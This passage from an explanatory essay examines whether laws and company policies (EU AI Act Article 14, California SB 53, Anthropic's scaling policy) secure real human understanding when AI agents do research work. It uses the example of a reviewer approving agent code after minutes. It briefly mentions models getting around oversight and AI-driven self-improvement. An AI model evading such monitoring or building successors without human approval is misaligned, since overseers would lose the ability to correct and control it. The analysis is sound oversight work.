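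Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics comes with a level at which a company should stop. The criticism is fair, but a company could set a level itself, provided it does so before it sees the results. For example, it might commit to running fewer agents whenever review misses more than twice as many serious faults per change as it did last year.

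## Rules that require a human in control

A company can move a stopping point it set for itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

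A law would bind the competitors too. But it has to describe what the human overseer does, and a person who understands nothing about the work may fit the description. One way to test a rule is to ask whether Priya, who approved 4,000 lines of code after reading the agent's summary, could have complied with it. If so, the rule doesn't prevent rubber-stamping.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known oversight duty is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The duty falls mainly on the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must enable its overseers to do five things.

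| What the overseer must be able to do | What this would mean for Priya |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing what kinds of mistake the agent makes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that she may rely too much on the agent's summary |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a three-point gain does and doesn't show |
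| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Being free to reject the change |
| Interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button | Being able to halt the agent |

Priya could reject the change or halt the agent without understanding either. The other abilities involve understanding, but Article 14 only requires the builder to make that understanding possible, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Bodkin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't specify how much an overseer has to understand. A builder could comply by supplying a good manual and a clear display, and Priya could still approve the change after four minutes.

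Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Priya probably had all three but lacked time. The article also mentions "the necessary support", which a court might decide includes enough time to do the job, but no court has had to rule on it.

The law is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, and its drafters evidently knew about the research. But they only ask that overseers stay aware of the bias. In Skitka's experiment, a lesson about such errors didn't help students notice what the aid had missed. The agent had missed the leaked test questions, so a course on automation bias might not have helped Priya notice them.

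Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The separation is important because two checks that shared one source failed on the Royal Majesty.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the part of the Act containing Article 14 among those with a new timetable. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for most high-risk uses as December 2, 2027, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

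### Whether the law reaches research inside a company

Article 14 won't cover Priya's agent in December 2027 either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, grading exams, assessing credit and policing, but not writing code for AI experiments. A company would have to comply with Article 14 if it used AI to decide which researchers to promote, but not if it used AI to choose the training data for its next model.

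The Act also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market. This exemption probably wouldn't cover a coding agent that the company already sells, but that doesn't matter here because such an agent isn't high-risk. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those that arise during development. A company could meet these duties without anyone understanding Priya's filter, because they concern the model and not its reviewers.

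Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public release miss much of the danger, because companies use their best models internally first. Recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public couldn't yet use.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to AI developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic endorsed the bill but warned that this threshold might leave out some powerful models. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

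SB 53 lets the company decide how its staff review agents' work, so Priya's approval would break no rule. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that described approvals like hers as an effective safeguard might be penalized, but only if someone found out how she worked.

### When a duty to oversee does harm

Some critics think oversight requirements can be worse than useless. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some policies forbid fully automated decisions, but an official can comply with a single click. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, as Priya was free to do. Others require the human's role to be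 "meaningful", which would exclude hers only if the policy defined the word well.

Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and may adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

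The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible, but his evidence does not measure this effect. His survey shows what the policies require, and the experiments he draws on show how badly people follow such requirements. Neither shows how many faulty systems agencies would have rejected if they could not cite a human overseer as a safeguard.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong, the overseer can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. As Naito puts it, such a person takes responsibility without keeping meaningful control. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France 447.

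If Priya's filter spoiled a trained model, the records would show that she had approved it. They might not show that eleven other requests were waiting or that a manager had set the pace. A rule that requires only a named approver would make it easier to blame her without making the mistake less likely to happen again.

The comparison with government is imperfect. A researcher can rerun an experiment, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have committed another crime. Researchers also know far more about AI than most officials know about the software they use. But an official can at least blame an outside vendor, while an AI company builds the system, uses it and employs the reviewer.

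### The reply from defenders of oversight

Defenders of oversight duties can answer that Green's examples show badly designed oversight, which calls for better rules rather than none. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes roughly this position. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts much of the criticism and rejects the assumptions that a system will hand over control when it meets a situation it can't handle, that a decision isn't automated if a human makes the final choice, and that the human always has the authority to disagree.

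One of its examples is an algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to set students' grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an outside advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An AI company could make the same mistake if it gave outside evaluators full access to its work but no power to stop any of it.

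The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions. Priya's oversight fails this test because her approval changed nothing. Even a conscientious expert would fail it if her changes couldn't improve the agent's work. An organisation can only know whether it meets the standard by comparing results with and without the reviewer, which few do.

The EDPS wants organisations to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, which is probably its most useful idea for AI research. If reviewers at a company approve nearly everything, managers would have to put in place safeguards that would stop a bad change even if nobody reviewed it. Human approval would then be an extra protection instead of the only one.

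Green and the EDPS agree that putting a person in the process achieves little by itself. Green would also require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Before handing a kind of work to agents, an AI company could meet the evidence requirement by showing that its reviewers catch faults planted in that work. Priya couldn't satisfy such a rule for long if she kept approving changes after four minutes.

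### Human approval for self-improvement

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that AI must not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They applied this to the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, which agents at AI companies now help with.

Priya would satisfy both conditions. She approved the change explicitly, and just starting the agent would count as assisting. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a company can't meaningfully follow the statement unless people understand what they approve. The scientists probably intended to require this understanding, but they didn't write it into the statement.

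Requiring human "assistance" was a fairly strong condition in 2024, because an AI system couldn't have built its successor without an enormous amount of human work. As agents take over more of that work, the same condition requires less of people. A rule would weaken less if it named the tasks people must keep, such as deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

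Some AI companies have set capability thresholds that call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that it can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

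Outsiders and Anthropic disagreed in early November about whether the company had reached this point. METR concluded on November 5 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's October figures showed Anthropic had crossed it by then. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

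On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, which makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic had admitted in a November 2 filing that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic stopped METR from publishing.

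Thresholds also differ between companies. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. Such thresholds measure how capable the models are or how fast research is going, and a company can cross them regardless of how well, or whether, people review the work. Google's result is therefore little evidence of whether its researchers review agents' work more carefully than Anthropic's do.

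Whether the threshold protects oversight therefore depends on what the company does after crossing it. Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue the intended goals, and risk reports that outsiders review.

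Priya could work under all of these measures and still understand no more than before. But the recordings would show that she spent four minutes on 4,000 lines, and a company that looked for such cases could act on them. Outside review can also catch errors. When METR examined Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Anthropic asks more of the industry than it promises to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's recommendation that developers who reach certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. A company would struggle to make that argument honestly if nobody there understood the research. But Anthropic commits only to "strive to advance" such recommendations, and doesn't promise to follow them regardless of what its competitors do.

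Anthropic came closest to requiring understanding in its filing of November 2. According to the summary in a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible, and it is considering a policy change to preserve human control. Priya would fall short of that standard. But the passage describes current plans, which the company can change, and it includes no way to check whether anyone understands the work.

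### A fourteen-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would include outside evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people (Amodei, 2026). He also announces voluntary steps by Anthropic, including an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable.

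A reviewer can comply with a waiting period without understanding what they are reviewing. A waiting period is also by far the easiest of these rules to enforce, because an outsider with access to the company's records only has to check two dates. A rule that requires understanding is much harder to enforce, because someone has to question the staff and judge their answers. This may be why companies and legislators have so far preferred rules about dates, documents and signatures.

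The benefit of the wait depends on how the staff spend it. They could test the new model on work they have already checked, to learn what mistakes it makes before they have to review hundreds of its changes. They could also hold comprehension audits of the research that produced the model. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that each audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time, so two full-time auditors could finish three or four in ten working days. But the staff could instead spend the two weeks supervising the previous model's agents and learn nothing about the new one before they start using it.
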